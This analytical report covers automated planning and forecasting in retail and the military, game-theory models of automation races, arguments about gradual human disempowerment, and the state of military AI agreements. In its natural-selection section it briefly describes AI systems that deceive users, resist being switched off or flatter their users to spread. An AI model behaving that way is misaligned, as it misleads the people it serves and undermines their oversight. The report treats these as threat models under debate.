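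It may also make staff more cooperative. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi's experiment with a drinks vending-machine business, found that workers were reluctant to take the software's advice about which drinks to stock, but became more willing once it used their own forecasts.

### Which changes tend to go wrong

Evidence from other firms suggests that the effect of human adjustments to forecasts depends on their direction. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. Optimism is a plausible explanation, since a buyer who likes a product will find reasons to order more of it.

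A manager may also give in to somebody else's interests. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of another set of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode the software 48% of the time. In 38% of all decisions they overrode it when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they left it alone when they could have improved on it. They did better with new products and with products whose demand was volatile. When they overrode the software, they cut the recommended stock 7% of the time for stores the company owned and 37% of the time for independently owned stores. According to the managers, the independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the software as a ploy to sell them more parts. The managers went along with them and often left out parts that would probably have sold.

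### Using software to screen the overrides

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested a way to keep managers' good price changes and drop the bad ones. Software sets most of its prices, but managers who specialise in a type of clothing can discount further. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two trials in which they blocked some of these discounts without telling the managers who had proposed them.

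The first trial lasted 15 days and covered about 32,900 products. It included only the half of overrides that looked worst when software predicted the profit margin under its own price and under the manager's. Blocking those overrides raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. One weakness of the managers' discounts was that they applied the same percentage in every country, while the software could discount a coat in Spain but not in Sweden.

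The second trial covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked every override. Revenue from the affected products fell by 38%, with no clear change in profit. Huelden and colleagues then split the overrides by predicted quality and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Two weeks is a short time to judge discounts, which managers often use to clear stock before a trend passes. The cost of unsold stock may appear only months later, so the trial probably understates the value of the managers' decisions, if anything.

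Under the screening method, a person proposes a discount, and software rejects it if the predicted loss is too large. This needs no extra staff, because the pricing software already makes the predictions. A company under pressure to stop people from making bad changes can therefore screen their changes at little cost instead of banning them all.

### Zara's shipments

The fashion chain Zara went further and replaced its store managers' proposals with shipments calculated by software. Each week Zara divides a limited number of each garment among its shops. Store managers used to request the quantities they wanted, and a warehouse team reconciled the requests with the available stock. Caro and Gallien worked with Zara to build the software, which they describe in *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (2010). It used the managers' requests as one input to its forecasts.

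The problem is hard for a manager who sees only one store. Zara's stores take a garment off display when one of its main sizes runs out. Suppose a store in Lyon has small and large shirts but no medium ones. With one medium shirt, it could put all the others back on display, so that shirt is worth far more there than in a store in Porto that already has five. The manager in Porto can't know this, and has good reason to ask for more anyway. The software first predicted how much each store would sell with each mix of sizes, then chose the shipments that would produce the highest total sales across the network.

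In a controlled pilot, sales rose by 3–4% compared with the old procedure. Caro and Gallien estimate that this added about $275 million in revenue for 2007, and Zara later used the software for all its products worldwide. The pilot is better evidence for machine drafting than the trials of overrides, because it compared two ways of producing the whole plan. But the gain probably came from using data from every store at once, which no store manager could have done, however skilled. A planner at headquarters with the same data and a good critic might have captured some of the gain, but not by hand, because there were thousands of combinations of shop, garment and size to settle every week.

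People at Zara still chose what to design and make. The software divided up existing garments, much as CADET worked out the timings for a scheme an officer had drawn.

### How Amazon's rule compares

The experiments only partly support Amazon's policy for products with a long sales history, such as detergent. In the first car-parts trial, merchants who kept older products against the software's advice lost money. In the later trial, changes to the forecasts for established products raised profit where margins were high and made no clear difference where they were low. The policy probably lost Amazon some sales of new products and of products whose brand had told its vendor manager about an advertising campaign. Upward changes go wrong most often, but raising an order because of a campaign uses information the software didn't have.

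Asking managers to justify their changes is a form of screening too, but Amazon's screening depended partly on whether a manager was willing to argue, while Zalando's depends on predicted profit. The doctors who used ONCOCIN resented having to justify themselves in the same way. If an override would earn $50 but takes an hour to get approved, a sensible manager won't bother, even when certain of being right. These small losses could add up across tens of thousands of products.

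Amazon may have had little choice, because its managers handled so many products. IESE Business School describes later research at Zara on software that recommended sale prices. Managers there overrode the software more often when they had too many recommendations to check, and those who overrode it most followed it more when they got clearer feedback on the revenue they achieved. A vendor manager with 50,000 products is in a worse position than Zara's managers, and would have less than three seconds for each if they all needed attention in a 40-hour week. Most overrides would then be hasty. Amazon might have done better to let managers change the orders for a few hundred new or very profitable products and leave the rest alone.

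Amazon hasn't published how restricting overrides affected its profit, so these trials can't settle whether the restriction was profitable. They suggest that a rival that kept some human judgement in the right places could have ordered slightly better than Amazon did.

### Start-ups built around AI

The wider evidence on firms is less direct. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared start-ups built around AI with other start-ups of the same age and industry. Their first sample was nearly 2,900 companies that went through Y Combinator, a programme for new firms, between 2020 and 2024. The AI firms had about 25% fewer workers, and the shares of managers and entry-level staff in their workforces were each roughly 15% smaller. Investors valued them about as highly as the other start-ups. In a larger sample of American start-ups with venture capital, the AI firms had only 12% fewer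 workers, according to HRD.

HRD also reports raw averages of 13 workers for Y Combinator's AI firms and 42 for the rest. The gap is almost 70%, so most of it reflects the firms' age and industry. Some of the remaining 25% may have other causes, since founders who choose AI could also prefer small teams. Kim and Koning describe the link as a correlation.

If the link is causal, it suggests competitive pressure, because a firm that needs a quarter fewer people has lower costs. But a valuation reflects expected future profits, and many of these firms may not survive. The study is even weaker evidence about planning. The smaller firms were those that had built AI into the product they sold. Firms whose job adverts named AI coding tools were no smaller than others after Kim and Koning allowed for other differences. One of the smaller firms, FazeShift, has ten people and sells software that sends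 invoices and collects payments, which is mostly execution. Its founders could be writing all the company's plans by hand. The smaller share of managers is a little more relevant, but managers supervise and review as well as plan, and Kim and Koning had no data on how managers divided their time.

### The OECD's data on competition

If automation were driving hold-outs from their markets, the firms that adopted AI might be gaining market power, the ability to keep prices well above costs. Using data on individual firms, the OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (July 2026) found no significant increase in market power among those that adopted older kinds of AI, which include most software that forecasts demand. It treated generative AI, which produces text and images, separately.

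That is mild evidence against the idea that purchasing software lets its users far outcompete other firms. It doesn't rule out pressure on firms that keep human buyers, because adopters could compete with one another, pass the savings on to customers and still undercut those firms. The category of adopters is also very broad. A factory that uses AI to spot cracked bottles counts, even if a person plans all its production.

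For generative AI, the OECD had only descriptive evidence of which firms' work the technology might affect. That evidence suggested opportunities for small firms, but also advantages for firms that already had strong capabilities. Firms that patented AI inventions, however, tended to increase their markups faster, especially in information technology. Those firms mostly sell AI, so their profits don't show that a shop or manufacturer has to use it.

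The OECD's earlier paper *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* adds that AI may reduce the size a firm needs to be efficient, though the effects depend heavily on the market. Amazon needed a team of scientists and several years to automate its orders. A new retailer can now subscribe to forecasting software and open without a buying department, so an established chain with human buyers may face more pressure from small newcomers than from Amazon.

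## Models of when a lone hold-out can survive

A rival's faster planning helped ruin People Express, yet slower online shops made a profit alongside faster ones. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how small changes in the stakes lead to such different outcomes.

### One example with four endings

Suppose two firms each choose whether to keep human drafters or let software draft their plans. The earnings in this example are invented, and are given in millions of dollars a year before rent and interest. If both firms keep human drafters, each earns 10. If only one automates, it wins customers from its rival and earns 13, while the hold-out earns 6. If both automate, neither wins customers from the other but both pay for the software, so each earns 8.

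Each firm earns more by automating, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps its drafters, the firm earns 13 by automating and 10 by not automating. If the rival automates, the firm earns 8 by automating and 6 by not automating. So both automate and earn 8 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had kept their drafters. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to keep the drafters doesn't help, because a firm that believed its rival's promise would gain 3 by breaking its own.

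Now suppose the hold-out has loyal customers and earns 9 instead of 6. Once one firm has automated, the other earns more by keeping its drafters (9) than by automating (8). So one firm automates, and the other keeps its drafters and survives. The hold-out is making the right choice, even though it may look like a failure because it earns far less than its rival's 13.

In a variant of the base case, a firm that automates alone earns only 9, perhaps because the software costs more than the extra customers are worth. Neither firm then wants to automate if the other holds back, so a mutual promise is enough, provided each trusts the other to keep it. If a firm thinks its rival will keep its drafters with probability q, it expects 10q + 6(1 − q) from keeping its own and 9q + 8(1 − q) from automating, so keeping them is better only if q is above two thirds.

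Finally, if each firm in the base case must pay a charge of 4 to automate, a lone automator earns 9 and two automators earn 4 each. Each firm then does better by keeping its human drafters, whatever its rival does, so both keep them and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 3 would have this effect, but with a charge of 1 both firms would still automate and earn 7 each.

| Version | Both keep drafters | Lone automator | Lone hold-out | Both automate | Result |
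|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 each | 13 | 6 | 8 each | Both automate |
| Hold-out loses less | 10 each | 13 | 9 | 8 each | One automates, one holds out |
| Automating alone pays less | 10 each | 9 | 6 | 8 each | Both keep drafters if they trust each other |
| Charge of 4 for automating | 10 each | 9 | 6 | 4 each | Both keep drafters |

These earnings show what a firm would choose, but its survival also depends on its other bills, as with the slow shop in a price war. The example leaves out customers. If both firms earn less because they have cut prices, customers may gain more than the firms lose.

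### The automation trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas ask why firms would race to dismiss workers when workers are also customers. Their model has N identical firms selling the same product. People do all the tasks at first, and each firm chooses what fraction of them to automate. Automating a task saves s, the difference between the wage w and the cost of the software, but each further task is harder to automate, at a rate k. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product, and owners spend nothing on it. Dismissed workers recover a share η of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes demand worth

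ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firm that automates keeps the whole saving. But all the firms sell at one market price, so the lost demand is spread evenly among them, and the firm that caused it bears only ℓ/N. Firms acting separately automate a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of their tasks. To maximise their total profit, they would automate only (s − ℓ)/k. As long as both fractions lie between 0 and 1, the difference is

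ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

In one of the paper's illustrations, scaled to a wage of $100 a task, software costs $30 a task, workers spend half their income on the product, and dismissed workers recover 30% of their pay. Automating a task then saves $70 and reduces demand by $35. With k at $100, a monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, because it bears all the lost demand. Two competing firms would automate 52.5%, seven would automate 65%, and a very large number would approach 70%. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears less of the lost demand it causes. Automating 35% of tasks raises profit by about $6 a task, averaged over all of a firm's tasks. The gain falls to less than $2 at 65% and to zero at 70%.

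If software is easy to install and saves less than the demand it destroys, and there are enough firms, the model reduces to the base case, a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm automates everything and earns less than if none had. Software that produces more per task doesn't help. Each firm hopes to use it to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

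### Why the model favours a tax

Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. A universal basic income adds a fixed amount to demand, so it doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A profit tax takes the same share of profit whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining and profit-sharing put money back in customers' pockets, but usually close only part of the gap. Voluntary agreements fail because each member gains by breaking them, and rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated. The tax works because it charges a firm for the damage it does to the others:

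τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With seven firms, the tax is $30 a task, which cuts automation from 65% to 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the lost demand and therefore the tax needed later.

This result has exceptions. A merger of the whole industry would work, as would a binding agreement among all the firms if they could observe each other's automation. If software becomes so cheap that automating everything maximises even the firms' joint profit, the tax would no longer correct anything, and Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a profit tax instead. A tax in only one country could also push automation abroad.

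A deeper objection is that the lost spending may reappear elsewhere. When income shifts from workers to owners, who save more of it, interest rates fall and other people are encouraged to borrow and spend. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would remove the case for a tax in an economy without frictions. They argue that demand is still lost when interest rates are already near zero, or when dismissed workers can't borrow against future pay. They also acknowledge that the effect may so far be too small to detect, so the model describes a possible trap and is not evidence that firms are in one.

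### What carries over to drafting

The demand effect mostly doesn't carry over to plan drafting. Drafters' pay is a small part of most wage bills, and many drafters stay on as reviewers or move to other work, as many of Amazon's vendor managers did. In the model, η is therefore close to 1 and the lost demand is close to zero. The effect doesn't apply to an army, because its staff officers aren't its customers.

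The general logic still applies wherever a firm keeps the gain from automated drafting but shares the harm with others. Training is a plausible example. A retailer that stops training junior buyers can hire experienced ones from its rivals, so it bears only part of the harm when the industry runs short of them. The gains also still cancel out, since two armies that both plan an hour faster gain no time on each other.

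Taxing automated drafting would be harder than taxing automated jobs. A tax office can get a rough count of lost jobs from payroll records. To tax drafting, it would have to find out whether a manager or the software came up with the main idea of each plan, and a firm could avoid the tax by having somebody type a vague instruction first.

### Cutting precautions to win

Competitors can also gain time by checking their work less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and suggests the model could apply to other technology races.

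Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

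Suppose there are n teams and none knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose from making its own win more dangerous.

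The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A μ of 2 means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, having more teams makes the winner more likely to be strong enough not to gamble. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five uninformed teams drops from 60% to 20%.

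In military planning, s could stand for the time people spend drafting and checking plans. The pressure to cut that time then depends on how much a side gains by cutting it. The gain is small when a brigade has to move (high μ) and large in network defence (low μ).

The model's payoffs fit planning less well. A disaster in the model is equally bad for everyone, but a careless plan mostly hurts the side that made it, which gives that side a stronger reason to check it. A plan that might set off a nuclear crisis is closer to the situation Armstrong and colleagues modeled.

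The model also does not show that the United States and China are safer because they know little about each other's planning software. Its uninformed teams still have a correct idea of the range of their rivals' abilities, which defence ministries lack if they rely on each other's publicity.

### The argument from natural selection

Competition could remove human drafters even if nobody works out the best choice, as long as organisations that choose badly shrink. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases a version of this argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, since there will be many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some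 more than others.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company first gives its software detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants. After a successful year, the company finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes, so the software now proposes the advertisements. Hendrycks similarly expects people to stop checking the software's work after months or years in which it has needed no correction. He concludes that companies and countries that resist will "simply be outcompeted".

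The three conditions don't determine how quickly that would happen. Suppose hold-outs and automators each start with half a market, and sales grow by 3% a year for hold-outs and 5% for automators. After 20 years, the hold-outs still have about 40% of the market, and their sales are 80% higher than at the start. If the hold-outs' sales shrank by 10% a year instead, they would have about 4% of the market. The argument therefore requires an estimate of the advantage of automating, which differs greatly between detergent orders and brigade attacks.

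Hendrycks also considers the argument that people should stay involved because varied groups often make better decisions. He thinks this will stop being true once AI is better at every kind of thinking, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults wouldn't improve its verdicts. But the car-parts merchants who improved their software's forecasts probably did so because they had information from manufacturers that the software lacked. People could keep that kind of advantage even after losing any advantage in intelligence, because it depends on who has the information.

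### Wild and domesticated software

Hendrycks also argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, such as ones that deceive their users or are hard to switch off. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whatever its intentions. His definition includes many cases in which AI automates a task and leaves somebody jobless.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but reply that these are only a minimum. Evolution in the wild mostly works through small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from one another. They therefore compare AI with domesticated animals, which people can breed to be docile and obedient even when competition between breeders is fierce.

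A partial answer in Hendrycks's paper is that people can select only for what they can see. A system that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful, particularly when it knows more than its users. For example, a planning tool that always praised the general's ideas might sell well. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision would be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things.

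This dispute matters less for human drafters than it seems to, because obedient software can replace them as thoroughly as selfish software can. It can probably do so more easily, since managers and commanders would be more willing to adopt it.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from single organisations to whole societies. According to the paper, economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, for example, had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. If AI does this work, that reason weakens, and competitors displace anyone who tries to keep people involved.

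The paper also notes that employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but have few equivalent obligations for software. In the two-firm example, these obligations act like a charge on keeping human drafters. The hold-out that earns 9 would survive without the charge but would automate if the charge exceeded 1.

Governments could restrain firms, but according to the paper, companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against the restraint. State support for people who have lost their wages can also create a new weakness, because they depend more on the state while it depends less on their taxes.

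Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control. This is a fair objection to the word "disempowerment", but the argument doesn't require past control. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, restates the core claim in terms of usefulness. Institutions have served people mainly because the institutions needed them. A store manager who never controlled the company could still lose influence when the company no longer needed the manager's weekly order.

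*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, doubts that competition is strong enough. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they face each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the two firms in the base case choose again every year, and each keeps its drafters until the other automates, then automates for good. The first to automate gains 3 that year and loses 2 in every later year. Holding back is worthwhile if each firm gives next year's earnings at least 60% of the weight it gives this year's.

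That only works if each side can see what the other is doing. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms can, and add that automation is hard to reverse and that cheating is harder to detect among many firms. The notes are more convincing about a handful of governments and AI companies than about thousands of retailers that decide separately how to write their orders. Even two governments would struggle to see who drafts each other's war plans. The notes also question whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all if the AI reliably served people's interests and decided better than they do. Someone who thinks it wouldn't be bad would have little reason to protect human drafting.

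Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. People notice what is happening and organise against it, so Jedlička expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries. The political reaction to AI pricing gives this some support, although it concerned personal data rather than human drafting. The same objection applies to the claim that automated planning reinforces itself.

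Jedlička also stresses that beliefs about a technology can make themselves true, as when a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to. In the base case, beliefs make no difference because each firm automates regardless of what it expects its rival to do. But where a trusted promise would be enough to keep both firms from automating, beliefs decide the outcome. If a widely repeated forecast that hold-outs are doomed lowered each firm's confidence in the other from 70% to 60%, both would automate, and the forecast would seem correct.

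## Military agreements and laws that reserve a role for humans

Rivals can stop a race by promising to hold back, but the promise is fragile unless neither gains much by cheating or each can see what the other is doing. Since 2024, governments have made several promises about keeping people in charge of military AI, and the United States also has its own rules. These mostly concern who approves or carries out the use of force, and have little to do with who drafts the plans.

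### Statements by American and Chinese leaders

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. China's official summary also affirmed human control, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The statement is a political commitment not backed by a treaty, inspections or penalties.

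A promise that humans will make the decision to use nuclear weapons protects their role in approving strikes. A president could keep that promise while choosing from a list of strikes that software had drafted.

The promise also required little of either side. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, as Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The promise is therefore weak evidence that either country would accept a limit it disliked. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

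Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that covered much more than nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of it. The first is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

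The first version could cover planning, since choosing where to cross a river is a military decision, but a commander who clicks "accept" on a machine's plan is also involved. The second version covers only the launch of major operations. Bessent didn't say whether a strike on a single radar station would count as major.

China's account is different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until the governments publish a text, it is safest to treat the understanding as one official's description of a conversation.

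A less ambitious agreement from September may prove more useful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. If software sent a group of ships to the wrong place, one government could use the channel to tell the other it was a mistake. The channel would help whether a person or a program had drafted the plan, so nobody would need to prove which it was.

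### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. For the convention's conference in November 2026, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to finish the draft in 2027. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) saw broad political support for controls because 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

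The convention works by consensus, however, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia objected, and the talks ran through the night. Early on 21 November the conference adopted a weaker mandate, which asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

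For now, the decision does not limit anyone's weapons. A binding treaty would probably have done little to preserve the role of human drafters either, because these talks are about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, which mostly concerns carrying out plans rather than drafting them. For example, if software plans an air raid but human pilots fly it and release every bomb, the raid uses no autonomous weapons even though a machine drafted the plan.

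States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without Russia. Governments took a similar route to the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, so a treaty negotiated this way might not reduce the pressure they put on one another.

### The A Coruña summit

The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its final text, *Pathways to Action*, is more relevant to planning than the Geneva talks are, because it covers both weapons and software that advises commanders. Under paragraph 12, such software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

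That wording can be read in at least two ways. If a program drafts three courses of action and a general picks one, the program has supported the general's judgement about which to choose but replaced the staff's judgement about what to offer. The rest of the paragraph doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it allows the degree of human involvement to vary with the operation, the technology, and people's training and fatigue.

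The text isn't legally binding. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed at first. The official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, has since grown to 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. More countries endorsed the texts of the first two summits, with more than 50 in 2023, including the United States and China, and more than 60 in 2024, when China stayed out. RSIS also points out that the 2026 text omits a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, which the summit's own expert commission had recommended.

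The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe also made some governments hesitate. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* presents the views of a Chinese analyst named Jin, who suggests that Washington wanted to avoid transparency and keep its freedom to use AI in battlefield decisions. Jin judges Beijing more favourably, attributing its refusal mainly to doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use".

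### The Pentagon's directive and American law

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

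The directive binds the American armed forces, but it is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes one of the memorandum's aims, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline was 3 September, so a new text may since have replaced the 2023 one.

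Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth on 12 June to ask how he would protect troops and civilians if the Pentagon's revision of its autonomous weapons policy shortened testing or reduced human judgement over force. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the senator credited the existing rules with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within set areas, resist manipulation and allow people to stop them. These safeguards apply to execution, so they would cover a drone that hunts for tanks but not a program that drafts a plan for officers to carry out with ordinary tanks.

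The update could change that, depending on how it defines a weapon. CSIS discusses treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. If the Pentagon did so, a planning tool such as Agent Network might need the same tests and reviews as an autonomous drone. This would slow the introduction of machine drafting, but it still wouldn't require a person to write the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have not produced an agreed definition either.

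Congress has put some protections into the annual defence authorization acts. Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the defence secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also sets a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's statement, by contrast, protects the human role in the decision itself.

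These provisions are modest, but the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has no authority over them because they are statutes. A rule on human drafting would therefore be much safer in a defence authorization act than in a directive.

| Instrument | Force | Role it protects |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political promise | Approval of nuclear use |
| US–China understanding, 2026 | Reported orally by the US, with no joint text | Some human involvement, most likely approval |
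| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Agreement to keep talking | None yet, and probably execution later |
| *Pathways to Action*, 2026 | Non-binding, 45 states | Human judgement, which review could satisfy |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Internal Pentagon policy, under revision | Approval and execution |
| Defence authorization act, fiscal year 2025 | Statute, as a statement of policy | Execution of a nuclear order |

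### A rule that a person writes first

None of these agreements or laws requires a person to write a plan, or to draft one before seeing the machine's. If any government has proposed such a rule, the proposal has not reached the main negotiations. The limits that the captains at Fort Polk suggested for their own brigade are closer to such a rule, but they were advice to one army's staffs.

One of the international proposals closest to requiring a human draft comes from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on arms control. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a person "in the loop" is not enough if AI chooses the information, frames the options or cuts the time for reflection. It says decision-makers should therefore have independent assessments, and enough time and authority to reject what the AI recommends. These measures directly address the weakness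 of human review, but a second program could supply the independent assessment, so even this proposal would not guarantee a human draft.

A rule requiring officers to plan first might read, "Before opening any machine-written course of action, a named officer must record the purpose of the operation, the main effort and the order of events." ONCOCIN, the cancer-treatment program, also had the doctor plan first. Following the rule would take a brigade perhaps 20 minutes, and tasks as urgent as missile defence would need exceptions.

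An officer could easily evade the rule by writing only "attack in the north" and letting the software write the rest of the plan. A stricter version could require the officer to name an alternative and explain why it was worse. That would make a token draft more work, though the officer could still invent a reason. The rule would probably work best in an army that already wanted its officers to think before using the software.

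### What a rival could inspect

It is harder to verify that a human drafted a plan than to count weapons. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile, which is large, takes years to build, and cannot quickly be turned into something else. But an officer can copy a machine's idea into a document in five minutes, and the finished document looks the same as one the officer thought up. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* makes a related argument that AI needs different instruments from nuclear weapons, because states can reduce and eventually eliminate their nuclear stockpiles but already use AI throughout intelligence analysis and military planning.

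Inspecting war plans would also reveal more than counting warheads does. A state can disclose how many warheads it has without disclosing where it would use them. But an inspector checking who wrote a war plan would want to see the drafts, and few governments would show a rival how they intend to defend their coast.

Logs partly address this problem, and REAIM's text already calls for states to keep audit trails and consider digital forensics. A planning system could record when an officer entered a concept and when the software first displayed one of its own. To guard against later changes, the staff could run each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and give the code to a neutral body. The code wouldn't reveal the plan, but changing a single word in the file would produce a different code. If the staff later released the file, anyone could confirm that it existed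 in the same form when the neutral body received the code.

A log would prove when the staff wrote the concept down, but not who thought of it, since an officer might have copied it from an unrecorded laptop. Logs are much more useful for catching careless violations, such as when a staff routinely opens the machine's plan first because it is easier.

Signed statements have a similar limit. An officer who signs the statement "I wrote this concept before seeing any machine's version" takes personal responsibility for it. Lying in an official statement is an offence in the American armed forces, so the army's own investigators can pursue a false one. But a foreign government can't prosecute the officer, and the officer's own country won't if superiors ordered the lie.

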